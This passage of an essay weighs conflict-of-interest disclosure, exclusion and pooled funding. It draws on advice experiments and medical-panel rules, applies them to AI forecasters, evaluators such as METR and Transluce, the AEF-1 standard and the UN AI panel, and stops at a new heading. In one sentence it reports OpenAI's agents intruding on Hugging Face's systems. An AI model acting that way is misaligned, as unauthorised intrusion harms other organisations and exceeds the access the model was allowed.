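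### Why advisers exaggerate more

One explanation is strategic exaggeration: advisers who expect clients to discount their advice inflate it to compensate. An adviser who wants a client to guess $22, and expects the client to subtract $3, suggests $25. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, admit that this makes little sense for a purely selfish adviser, who would already have exaggerated as much as possible. The explanation applies to advisers who were holding back before disclosure and now think they need to exaggerate more.

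The test of this explanation gave mixed results. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected clients who knew about the conflict to dismiss obvious exaggerations.

The other explanation is moral licensing. Most advisers feel some duty to the client, and disclosing a conflict can ease their guilt about neglecting that duty because the client has been warned. Loewenstein and colleagues describe strong evidence for this from a study in which people judged it less unethical to mislead a client if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict. The study shows that disclosure provides an excuse, but it measured moral judgements rather than the advice people gave, so it doesn't show how much of the exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment came from advisers using that excuse.

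### Why clients discount too little

Clients may fail to correct for a conflict because people find it hard to set advice aside and start again. A number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even if they know the number is unreliable. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

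Clients also need to know how much a conflict distorts advice. In the coin-jar experiment, they knew advisers wanted a high estimate, but not how far the advisers would go to get one. Cain adds that people usually associate conflicts with deliberate dishonesty, although much of the bias is unintentional. A client who is sure an adviser is honest may therefore see no reason to discount the advice.

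Loewenstein and colleagues report that people who received one piece of conflicted advice took it almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. Also hearing from an adviser with no conflict helped them discount it, but only when they received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased.

In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated and extended the coin-jar research and found that disclosure helped laypeople when unbiased advisers were available. Without them, disclosure could help when the adviser knew only a little more than the client, but it did harm when the adviser knew much more. It could also hurt clients whose conflicted adviser had given them sound advice, presumably because they discounted it unnecessarily. Most of the conflicted advice in Robertson's data was not biased.

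### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Clients may follow bad advice even when they recognize that it is bad. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each client with an adviser they didn't know. The client chose between two dice games with different prizes. Almost everyone in an earlier test had preferred game A, but conflicted advisers won a roll of their own only if the client chose game B. Clients saw the full list of prizes, so they didn't need the adviser's knowledge. The adviser handed over the recommendation in person and watched the client choose.

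The share of clients who chose the worse game rose from 42 percent when the conflict was secret to 76 percent when advisers disclosed it. Slightly more advisers recommended the worse game in the disclosure group, but this does not explain the gap, because the share of clients who followed that recommendation also rose, from 53 to 81 percent. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less than those who did not, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing.

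Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a beggar's request. Once both people know that the adviser will gain from a particular choice, it feels mean to refuse. People may also fear giving offence, since a patient who turns down a treatment after the doctor has disclosed a payment may seem to be accusing the doctor of corruption. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found this fear in three studies of medical scenarios and one field experiment with money at stake. It appeared whether the conflict was large or small, and whether the adviser chose to disclose it or had to.

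Both pressures weaken when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict. The panhandler effect also weakens when clients can decide in private or change their minds later. These results support changing how conflicts are disclosed, for example by having a hospital inform patients before they meet the doctor.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest, which advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not do. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while clients saw only a small corner of it. Clients earned $5 if they guessed the total to within ten. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the client guessed too high. In the second, advisers could choose between this arrangement, which paid up to $10, and one that paid $5 if the client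 guessed accurately.

| | Conflict imposed, undisclosed | Conflict imposed, disclosed | Conflict optional, no disclosure | Conflict optional, disclosure required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisers with a conflict | 100% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Average overstatement in advice (dots) | 29 | 92 | 62 | 8 |
| Clients within ten dots | 27.5% | 13% | 14% | 35% |
| Client's average pay | $1.37 | $0.65 | $0.71 | $1.73 |

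Disclosure backfired when advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest, as it had with the coin jars, although the fall in clients' pay could have been due to chance. When advisers could refuse, a disclosure rule roughly halved the number who accepted the conflict, and clients earned more than twice as much. About three-quarters of the advisers who refused gave an ethical reason. Advisers who refused earned less on average than those who accepted.

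A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose. In this group, 24 percent accepted the conflict, compared with 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory and 39 percent when there was no disclosure. Voluntary disclosure may have worked because clients learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Readers of an ordinary article are not told this and may not notice that a disclosure is missing.

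Disclosure helped by reducing the number of conflicted advisers, not by making the remaining ones more honest. In the third experiment, those who remained overstated the number of dots by between 136 and 146 on average, whatever the disclosure rule. The benefit may be smaller outside the laboratory, where refusing a conflict can cost much more than a few dollars. The federal register of company payments to American doctors, for example, barely reduced those payments.

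### Professional norms and reputation

The effect of disclosure may also depend on what advisers think their job requires. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of the norms of their setting. Disclosure tended to make advice more biased when ordinary people played financial advisers, a role in which they expected self-interest, and less biased when they played medical advisers, whom they expected to put patients first. Among real financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias. This is a serious challenge to the coin-jar result, because students who advise strangers about coins have no professional norms to be reminded of.

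Laboratory advisers also have little reason to worry about future business. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added this concern to a version of the coin-jar experiment with 72 participants. Clients chose between two advisers based on star ratings from earlier rounds, then used the chosen adviser's estimates to pick one of two jars. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and another 50 cents if the client picked jar A.

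Without disclosure, advisers showed no bias towards jar A, so competition for clients was enough to keep them honest. When clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued a jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. These clients did not rate the advisers lower for this, and they were more likely to pick jar A than clients who did not know about the bonus, even when the advisers' estimates were the same.

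Reputation therefore removed the original bias, and disclosure brought some of it back. This bias was small, about 3 percent of the value of an average jar, and only marginally significant in some analyses. Deck and Tracy note that the bonus was small compared with what advisers earned from being popular, and that clients received some information after each round about whether they had chosen well. Reputation might restrain advisers less when their conflict is larger or their clients never learn the outcome.

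Other experiments on reputation favour disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe an experiment in which Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure helped when clients could punish bad advice.

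Evidence from real clients is more limited. Deck and Tracy cite a field experiment in which Rose and colleagues told patients about their doctors' financial ties to industry. The patients became more aware of these ties, but they were no less likely to attend their appointments and reported the same trust in their doctors. There is little sign that they used the disclosure to protect themselves.

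### Cain and Banker's reply

Cain and Banker argue that the favourable experiments make dishonesty too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie, and feedback then exposed the lie to the client. Church and Kuang made an adviser who had given bad advice certain to lose money if the client asked for a penalty, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew which option was better for the client but the financial advisers could plausibly claim to be unsure, so the difference between the two groups may not have come from professional norms.

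Real advisers seldom know the right answer. Cain and Banker give the example of doctors with ties to opioid manufacturers who overprescribed the drugs. Many could plausibly have believed the drugs were appropriate. A patient learns from disclosure that such a doctor might be biased, which is much less useful than learning that the doctor has lied before. Disclosure also cannot make the doctor objective, because an unknowingly biased doctor already believes the advice is sound.

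Cain has an intellectual stake in the dispute as an author of the original experiment, but the criticism of the reputation studies is convincing. It also helps explain Deck and Tracy's result, since they used coin jars so that advisers could always claim to believe their estimates.

The criticism works less well against Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, which Cain and Banker do not discuss. In those experiments, advisers knew the exact number of dots both when disclosure backfired and when it helped, so the clarity of the lie can't explain the difference. The coin-jar experiment is unrealistic, partly because its advisers were anonymous and had no professional duties, and the payments were tiny. In the dissertation, Cain warns against concluding that disclosure generally does harm, and expects it to help experienced clients such as institutional investors and lawyers, who know how much to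 discount the advice.

### Public forecasts about AI

A published forecast of AI catastrophe reaches many readers the author never meets. Opponents can answer it in public, and it may be decades before anyone learns the outcome. None of the experiments above tested advice of this kind, so any conclusion about AI has to be inferred from how each mechanism works.

Pressure to comply should mostly disappear when the advice is written, because readers form their opinions in private, can change them later, and do the author no obvious favour by agreeing. The pressure could return in a closed meeting. A minister who hears from a company's safety researcher may feel awkward about rejecting the advice, since that could imply that the researcher's shares have affected it. Making the disclosure compulsory would not remove this awkwardness, but an official could reduce it by giving the minister a note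 of the researcher's interests before the meeting.

Disclosure is unlikely to stop readers from anchoring on an expert's estimate. Someone who reads that the chance of human extinction is 5 percent has few other figures to start from, and learning who employs the author doesn't give them another. Rival forecasts do, but the conditions in which a second opinion worked are rare in this field, because few prominent experts have no stake and readers can't see which forecast is biased. Readers also may not know in which direction to correct for bias. The clients in the coin-jar experiment knew that conflicted advisers wanted a high estimate, whereas an AI company can gain from either reassurance or alarm.

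Disclosure may also make an author more persuasive. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) studied blog posts, which are more like public forecasts than a jar of coins is. Readers trusted a blogger more when the post included a short, clear disclosure, because they took it as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when they stopped to think about the disclosure. "The author works at Anthropic" could easily have the same effect, and the inference would be partly right, since the author probably knows more about the company's models than most outsiders.

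The effect of disclosure on the forecasters themselves is harder to predict. Strategic exaggeration should be riskier in public, because opponents can easily attack an inflated figure and anyone can compare it with the author's earlier estimates. Moral licensing depends on the author's conscience, so a large audience might not prevent it. If Sah is right about norms, a forecaster who thinks of the work as science may become more careful after writing a disclosure, while one defending an employer may feel freer to exaggerate. Public criticism might restrain both, but the advisers in Deck and Tracy's study became biased even though clients were rating them.

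Slow feedback weakens the case for relying on reputation. The clients in Deck and Tracy's experiment learned the value of their chosen jar after every round, but readers can't rate someone on a forecast of extinction in time for the rating to be useful. They can check shorter-term forecasts, such as when a model will pass a particular test, and a record of these would help them judge the forecaster. However, someone who predicts test scores well can still be wrong about catastrophe.

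The best evidence for disclosure is that it leads advisers to refuse conflicts, but this applies to some AI experts much more than others. A professor can turn down a consulting fee from OpenAI, and a third-party evaluator can turn down a donation from Anthropic's staff. An Anthropic employee can't avoid the conflict without leaving the company, and may already own shares worth far more than any future salary. That employee is much like the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, who had to disclose a conflict they could not escape. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to improve the advice of outside experts than that of employees, provided the outside experts know about the rule before they accept the money.

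## The case for excluding people and money with a stake

Disclosure leaves the conflict in place. Supporters of exclusion argue that if experts can't see their own bias and readers can't correct for it, it is safer to remove the interest before anyone makes the judgement. That way, nobody has to prove that a particular expert was biased. American courts already apply this approach to federal judges, who must withdraw from a case if they own even one share in a company that is a party to it.

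An expert can step aside from a single judgement, and an organisation can refuse money from interested donors. An expert can also give up a financial stake without leaving the job. For example, a frontier AI company could pay its safety researchers in cash instead of shares. Their salaries would still come from the company, but their wealth would no longer depend on its share price. The cash would have to match the value of what other staff receive, or the company would be penalising people for choosing safety work.

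### Rules for expert panels

Medicine excludes people with conflicts of interest mostly from the panels that write treatment guidelines, since one biased recommendation can affect millions of patients. The US Institute of Medicine set the best-known standard in 2011, in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. Under that standard, panel members should sell investments that the guideline could affect. Specialists with conflicts should serve only if the panel can't do without them, and should be a minority. The chair should have no conflicts. The stricter rule for chairs makes sense because a chair influences the agenda and the wording as well as casting a vote.

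*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panelist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. A tie to a company counts as relevant even if the company only makes a product that competes with the one under review. This rule keeps the specialists' knowledge on the panel, but they can still persuade the people who vote.

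International bodies differ in how publicly they handle experts' declarations of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare three of them in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

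All three bodies can act on the interests that experts disclose. The European agency bars current employees of drug companies from its committees, and since 2015 it has also restricted experts who plan to take a job in the industry. The WHO can keep an expert out of all or part of a meeting. The IPCC can ask an author to resolve a conflict or stand down. Authors may disclose more on the IPCC's confidential forms than they would in a public database, but outsiders then have to trust the committee that reads the forms.

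### Whether exclusion changes recommendations

No trial appears to have randomly assigned topics to panels with and without conflicts, so the evidence comes from comparing existing panels and votes. Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled such comparisons in a 2020 review. Guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to favour a drug or device if their authors had financial conflicts, and advisory committee reports were 1.20 times as likely, but either result could be due to chance. When the reviewers added opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the combined figure was again 1.26, with a confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.44. Lundh and colleagues found a similar figure, 1.27, for the results of company-sponsored trials. As with the trials, the link may exist because companies form ties with experts who already like their products.

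In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues came closer to testing an exclusion rule by recounting votes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs, leaving out the conflicted members. Support for the drug fell at most meetings, but the majority stayed on the same side every time. This is weak evidence for exclusion, though a recount can't remove any influence the conflicted members may have had on their colleagues' votes through what they said beforehand.

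A later study of the same committees, published by Genevieve Pham-Kanter in 2014, suggests that some financial ties matter much more than others. It found that in votes from 1997 to 2011, members with no financial ties supported a company's drug about 52 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for members with ties only to that company. Members who also had ties to its competitors did not show this tendency. A ban on exclusive ties might therefore remove much of the bias while excluding fewer experts than a ban on all ties.

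An employee with shares in one AI company has about as exclusive a tie as anyone could have. The drug votes are a reasonable guide for questions about that company, such as whether its safeguards are adequate, and the employee should step aside from those. The votes are a poorer guide when the question is whether advanced AI is dangerous in general. Rival drug companies want opposite verdicts on a particular drug, so an expert's ties to several of them can cancel out, but rival AI companies may all benefit from the same verdict on regulation, in which case a consultant to four of them would not be neutral.

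### How METR and Transluce treat donations

For third-party evaluators of AI, exclusion has mostly concerned donations and shares. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's criteria for choosing evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria do not specify whether a gift from an Anthropic employee would make an evaluator dependent on Anthropic.

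METR and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, answer that question differently.

| | METR | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money from AI companies | Has accepted none | Permits it with limits, but received none in 2025 |
| Gifts from company employees | Refuses them if the donor works at a frontier company | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
| Free use of AI models or computing | Makes significant use of it | May accept it, and names it in research that relied on it |
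| Staff with a conflict | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant |

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 percent of the organization's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. Transluce refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and it owns no shares in AI developers.

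Gifts from Anthropic employees can put financial pressure on an evaluator, though there is a fair argument for accepting them. An employee who donates is not the company, can't cancel the evaluator's access and may want it to find problems. Several donors who act separately also have less power than one large one. But these donors share an employer, and much of their wealth depends on the same share price. A report that damaged Anthropic could reduce both what its staff can afford to give and their willingness to give, without any of them making a threat. Transluce's managers know before they publish that losing a third of its income would hurt the organization.

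METR's rule removes that pressure, but AI companies still give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for their models. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If the companies withdrew them, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less work. Tokens are a smaller worry than shares because they don't make any evaluator richer, but they fit poorly with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not be operationally dependent on the company.

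Both rules also cover less than they appear to. METR refuses gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction, but its rule doesn't cover investors in those companies. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. If Tallinn still holds those shares, a gift from the fund raises much the same concern as one from an Anthropic engineer.

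Transluce counts donors as "developer employees" only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in March and donated the proceeds of Anthropic shares in April would not be counted in the published percentage. This gap will matter more once Anthropic staff can sell most of their stock. Both organisations could close it by asking where the money for large gifts came from instead of where the donor works.

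METR's rule is better for an evaluator whose main job is to judge particular companies. Unlike a bare claim of independence, though, Transluce's figures let readers see how much money is involved and how the share changes from year to year.

### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, the association of research organisations whose shared funders and staff Bak-Coleman had already criticised, has written a common standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). It requires that the company under evaluation have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular kinds of conflict. AEF-1 therefore forbids control but requires only disclosure for most other ties.

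Bak-Coleman complains that the standard shows no engagement with the research on conflicts of interest in other fields, and lists several gaps.

#### Past and future jobs

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer can answer no. Academic journals normally ask about past ties too. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

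The clearest case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared two weeks before Anthropic went public. METR disclosed that one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman points out that the checklist still accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

Discussing a job with a company is arguably a worse conflict than having worked there. A former employee may feel loyalty or resentment, or may still own shares, but the company no longer decides their salary. A candidate could worry about annoying the company while it decides whether to hire them. The European Medicines Agency's rule on experts who plan to join the industry deals with this situation. An evaluator could easily do the same by moving anyone in job talks to a different company's assessment until the talks end and for some time afterwards.

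There is no sign that the job talks changed METR's findings. Anthropic's redactions were a larger problem, and recusal would not have solved it, because an evaluator with no conflicts would have faced the same redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had done this and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

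Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested an OpenAI model. Another left OpenAI, joined METR and received credit for work on a report that assessed OpenAI. Researchers would routinely disclose such ties in a journal. The ties don't obviously call for exclusion, since people who have worked inside a company are often the ones who know how to test its models.

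#### Competitors' stakes

AEF-1's ban on control applies only to the company under evaluation. OpenAI could financially control an organisation that assesses Anthropic without breaking the ban, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. The cardiologists' rule is stricter because it treats a tie to a competitor like a tie to the product's maker.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, shows why this could matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company. Any bias would presumably be against OpenAI, which chose Goodfire anyway. Confidentiality may be a bigger concern, because Goodfire would be working inside OpenAI while one of its investors competes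 with OpenAI.

#### Family, friends and donors

AEF-1 covers shares held directly by an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependant. To show what it misses, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation group with money from an investor in the company. During an evaluation, his sister offers him a job at the AI company at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this.

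The fable also covers donors. AEF-1 doesn't require anyone to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies. An evaluator can own no shares, employ nobody who owns shares and still depend on a foundation whose endowment rises with Anthropic's value. Having large donors disclose their stakes would cost the evaluator little. Refusing money from every donor with a stake would cost far more, because the large philanthropies have ties to the industry.

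Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may go easy on a company so that it invites them back. An evaluator's own conflict policy can't fix this while the company chooses who gets access.

#### The evaluators' defence

People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing to AEF-1 itself. AEF-1's best defence is its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which is wide enough to cover talks about a job, siblings and past consulting. The evaluator METR went beyond the checklist's narrow question in its disclosure. Transluce also requires staff to report potential conflicts, and it can recuse them or give their work extra scrutiny.

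But a general duty to disclose leaves each evaluator to decide what is relevant, and people with conflicts are poor judges of that. Specific questions would make omissions harder to excuse and let readers compare evaluations. AEF-1 could add half a page of questions covering the past four years, any talks about a job, ties to competitors, close relatives and major donors' AI holdings.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

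The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence on AI for governments. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN's *Panel Members* page describes five as working for large companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Others have founded or run smaller AI businesses, and one founded Alibaba's cloud division. None is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic. Most members are academics, so on employment alone the panel would meet the standard used in medicine that members with conflicts of interest should be a minority.

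UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained from the appointment vote and objected to Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The objection concerned ties to a government as much as to a business, and company-focused rules like AEF-1 do little to address government ties.

The UN's AI panel began without agreed rules on conflicts of interest. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that set out no process for writing rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, all member states meet to decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

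In July 2026, after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for naming its donors without giving the amounts or conditions of their funding. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel had also published no declarations of members' interests. The critics stress that this is "not evidence of capture". They asked for full declarations from every member, details of all funding, and a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. They also asked for pooled funding and a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims.

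The critics did what they asked of others and disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it too had received money from the Omidyar Network.

Two months later, Nafeez Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN then acknowledged conflicts, according to the headline of Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. Acknowledging a conflict is not admitting bias, and a tie to a company's donor or investor is weaker than a job at the company. Even so, the UN handled this poorly, because its acknowledgement followed a press investigation. The European Medicines Agency routinely publishes its experts' interests.

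Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, presents a different problem because the money comes from a government. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that Britain planned in 2025 to award £720,000 without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The government's first reason was his role as chair of the International AI Safety Report, which it had commissioned. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a British funding programme and leads a project it funds. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed but objects that nobody has been shown to review the roles together.

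Under the Institute of Medicine's standard, a chair should have no conflict of interest. Counting public research grants as conflicts would be harsh, since it would disqualify most senior scientists. A chair could still stand aside from decisions about a programme that funds the chair's own work, and a standing committee of the kind Tucker and colleagues want could compare the roles.

### Whether convictions count as conflicts

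Some of the complaints about the UN panel have little to do with money. Its preliminary report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and the July critics noted that this matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. In October, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticized the panel's first brief on a single topic, an incident in which OpenAI's agents intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The critics thought the panel had treated bad corporate conduct as a technical failure of the model. They don't suggest that anyone paid for this emphasis, and if it is a bias, it comes from what the members believe.

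Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy's 2016 article *Why Having a (Non)Financial Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* makes the main argument against treating researchers' beliefs and training as conflicts of interest. Every researcher has beliefs, training and favourite theories, and can't give them up the way one can return a fee. If all of these count, everyone has a conflict and the term no longer distinguishes some researchers from others. The wider definition also helps people with industry money, who can reply that their critics are just as conflicted. Bero and Grundy don't deny that beliefs can bias research, but they think other methods deal with this better than conflict rules do.

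Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth have argued the other side in medical journals. They hold that non-financial interests can do as much harm as money and are often linked to it, since a researcher's reputation also brings grants and promotion. They argue that non-financial interests shouldn't be ignored just because it is hard to decide which ones count, and that an interest can be managed without excluding the person who has it. Thompson's definition partly supports them, because it lists reputation and the good of friends among the secondary interests.

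The IPCC's policy is a workable compromise. It reserves "conflict of interest" for cases where someone could gain directly and materially from a report, and treats a strongly held view as a bias to balance by choosing authors who disagree. A panel on AI risk needs a similar distinction. People who have spent ten years predicting catastrophe or mocking that prediction have reputations at stake, but excluding them all would leave few people who have thought seriously about the question. If the panel's organisers ignore beliefs, however, they could fill it with members of one movement who hold no shares, take no company money and agree about nearly everything.

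Conflict-of-interest rules can cover ties within a movement more easily than the beliefs that go with them. Many people in AI safety met through effective altruism, and belonging to such a community can bring a grant, a job, a shared office or a partner, all of which a rule can name. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has asked staff who investigate grants to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and professional mentors wherever these overlap with their work. The list doesn't include shared convictions. For each listed tie, the legal team decides whether the staff member must disclose it to other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw.

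Such a rule might also cover social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the legal standard for auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

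The auditors' standard makes sense for individuals. An evaluator who used to live with the head of an Anthropic safety team shouldn't assess that team's work, and METR could assign someone else. Disqualifying the whole organisation is harder to justify unless the ties reach the people who run it or approve its reports. Strict rules are workable in accountancy because another firm can usually take the audit, but few organisations can yet assess a frontier model. Open Philanthropy's policy allows for this by making the response to a conflict depend partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. METR's disclosure refers only to "some METR staff", so outsiders can't tell whether the people with close ties to Anthropic were the ones who assessed it.

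## The case for pooled research funds run at arm's length

An evaluator that turns down every donor with a stake still has to pay its staff. Supporters of pooled funding think industry should provide the money, since it creates the risks and can afford the research, but that companies should not choose the researchers or see the results first. Under this model, companies pay into a common fund, a body that none of them controls awards the grants, and a firewall stops them from steering or suppressing the work.

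Disclosure leaves readers to correct for a conflict, which they do badly, and exclusion can leave researchers without money. A pooled fund run at arm's length addresses both problems. If well designed, it pays researchers the same whatever they find, so they have less reason to please anyone. It can also require them to publish all their results, which would prevent the selective publication that Oostrom found in drug trials.

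### The Health Effects Institute

The best-known success is the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston, which studies air pollution. In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test whether their emissions harmed people's health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the research of that period as "dueling, defensive science". Greenbaum, then HEI's president, recounts that the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to set up a joint institute, which opened in 1980. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor.

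The EPA and the main industry sponsors jointly agree on HEI's board but have no further say in appointments. The board appoints a Research Committee, which chooses studies by open competition, and a separate Review Committee, which examines the finished work.

Researchers can publish in any journal they like, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran. HEI publishes the report, whatever the result, with a commentary by the Review Committee. This makes it hard for anyone, including the researchers, to bury an unwelcome finding. HEI takes no position on policy because its board fears that people would read later findings as support for that position.

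Sponsors still have some influence over which questions HEI studies, because they help set priorities in a research plan that HEI renews every five years, together with its funding. This keeps the research useful to them, but the plan could leave out a question that neither the EPA nor the car industry wants answered.

HEI's results have disappointed both sides at different times. In one study, nearly 90 older adults breathed ozone in a laboratory, and the researchers found no clear sign of harm to the heart or blood vessels, which suited industry. HEI also funded three teams to study low levels of pollution in populations totaling about 100 million people in the United States, Canada and Europe. The teams found higher death rates even where the air already met official limits, which was unwelcome to companies facing tighter rules. Two examples can't prove that HEI is impartial, but a fund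 controlled by one side would be unlikely to produce both results.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's hardest test came from a study it had not funded. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The link was strongest for fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. A larger study using American Cancer Society data found a similar pattern, and in 1997 the EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles.

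The limits would be expensive for industry, and companies and their allies in Congress demanded the raw data. They argued that the researchers might have made errors, or that poverty, other pollutants or differences between the cities might explain the deaths. The Harvard team had promised thousands of participants confidentiality and would not release their records. Each side had a reasonable argument, since outsiders couldn't check a study behind a costly regulation, and publishing the data would have broken the team's promise.

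Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent check. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, who had not been involved in the original work, and gave it access to all the data under rules that protected participants' privacy.

Krewski's team first audited the data by comparing samples with the original questionnaires and death certificates. The date of death was wrong in 2 of 250 records, and the cause of death was wrong in 2. Errors were more common in the records of exposure to dust and fumes at work, at about 6 percent. The team then repeated the original calculations and found a 28 percent difference in death rates between the dirtiest and cleanest cities, almost the same as Harvard's figure.

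Next, the team tried other statistical methods and added factors that critics thought might explain the deaths, such as local income, climate and other pollutants. The link between fine particles and death held in most of these tests. But it was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide. HEI published these qualifications along with the main result in 2000.

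The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) presents the reanalysis as a model for checking research that affects policy. The claim is fair, though HEI has an obvious interest in making it. The firewall allowed a team that industry had reason to trust to examine records that Harvard could not give to industry. It couldn't fix any flaw in Harvard's study design, and it didn't end the argument. In 2018 the EPA's new leadership proposed restricting the use of studies whose data were not public, which would have affected Six Cities again. The agency adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, and a court struck it down within weeks.

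#### Speed and money

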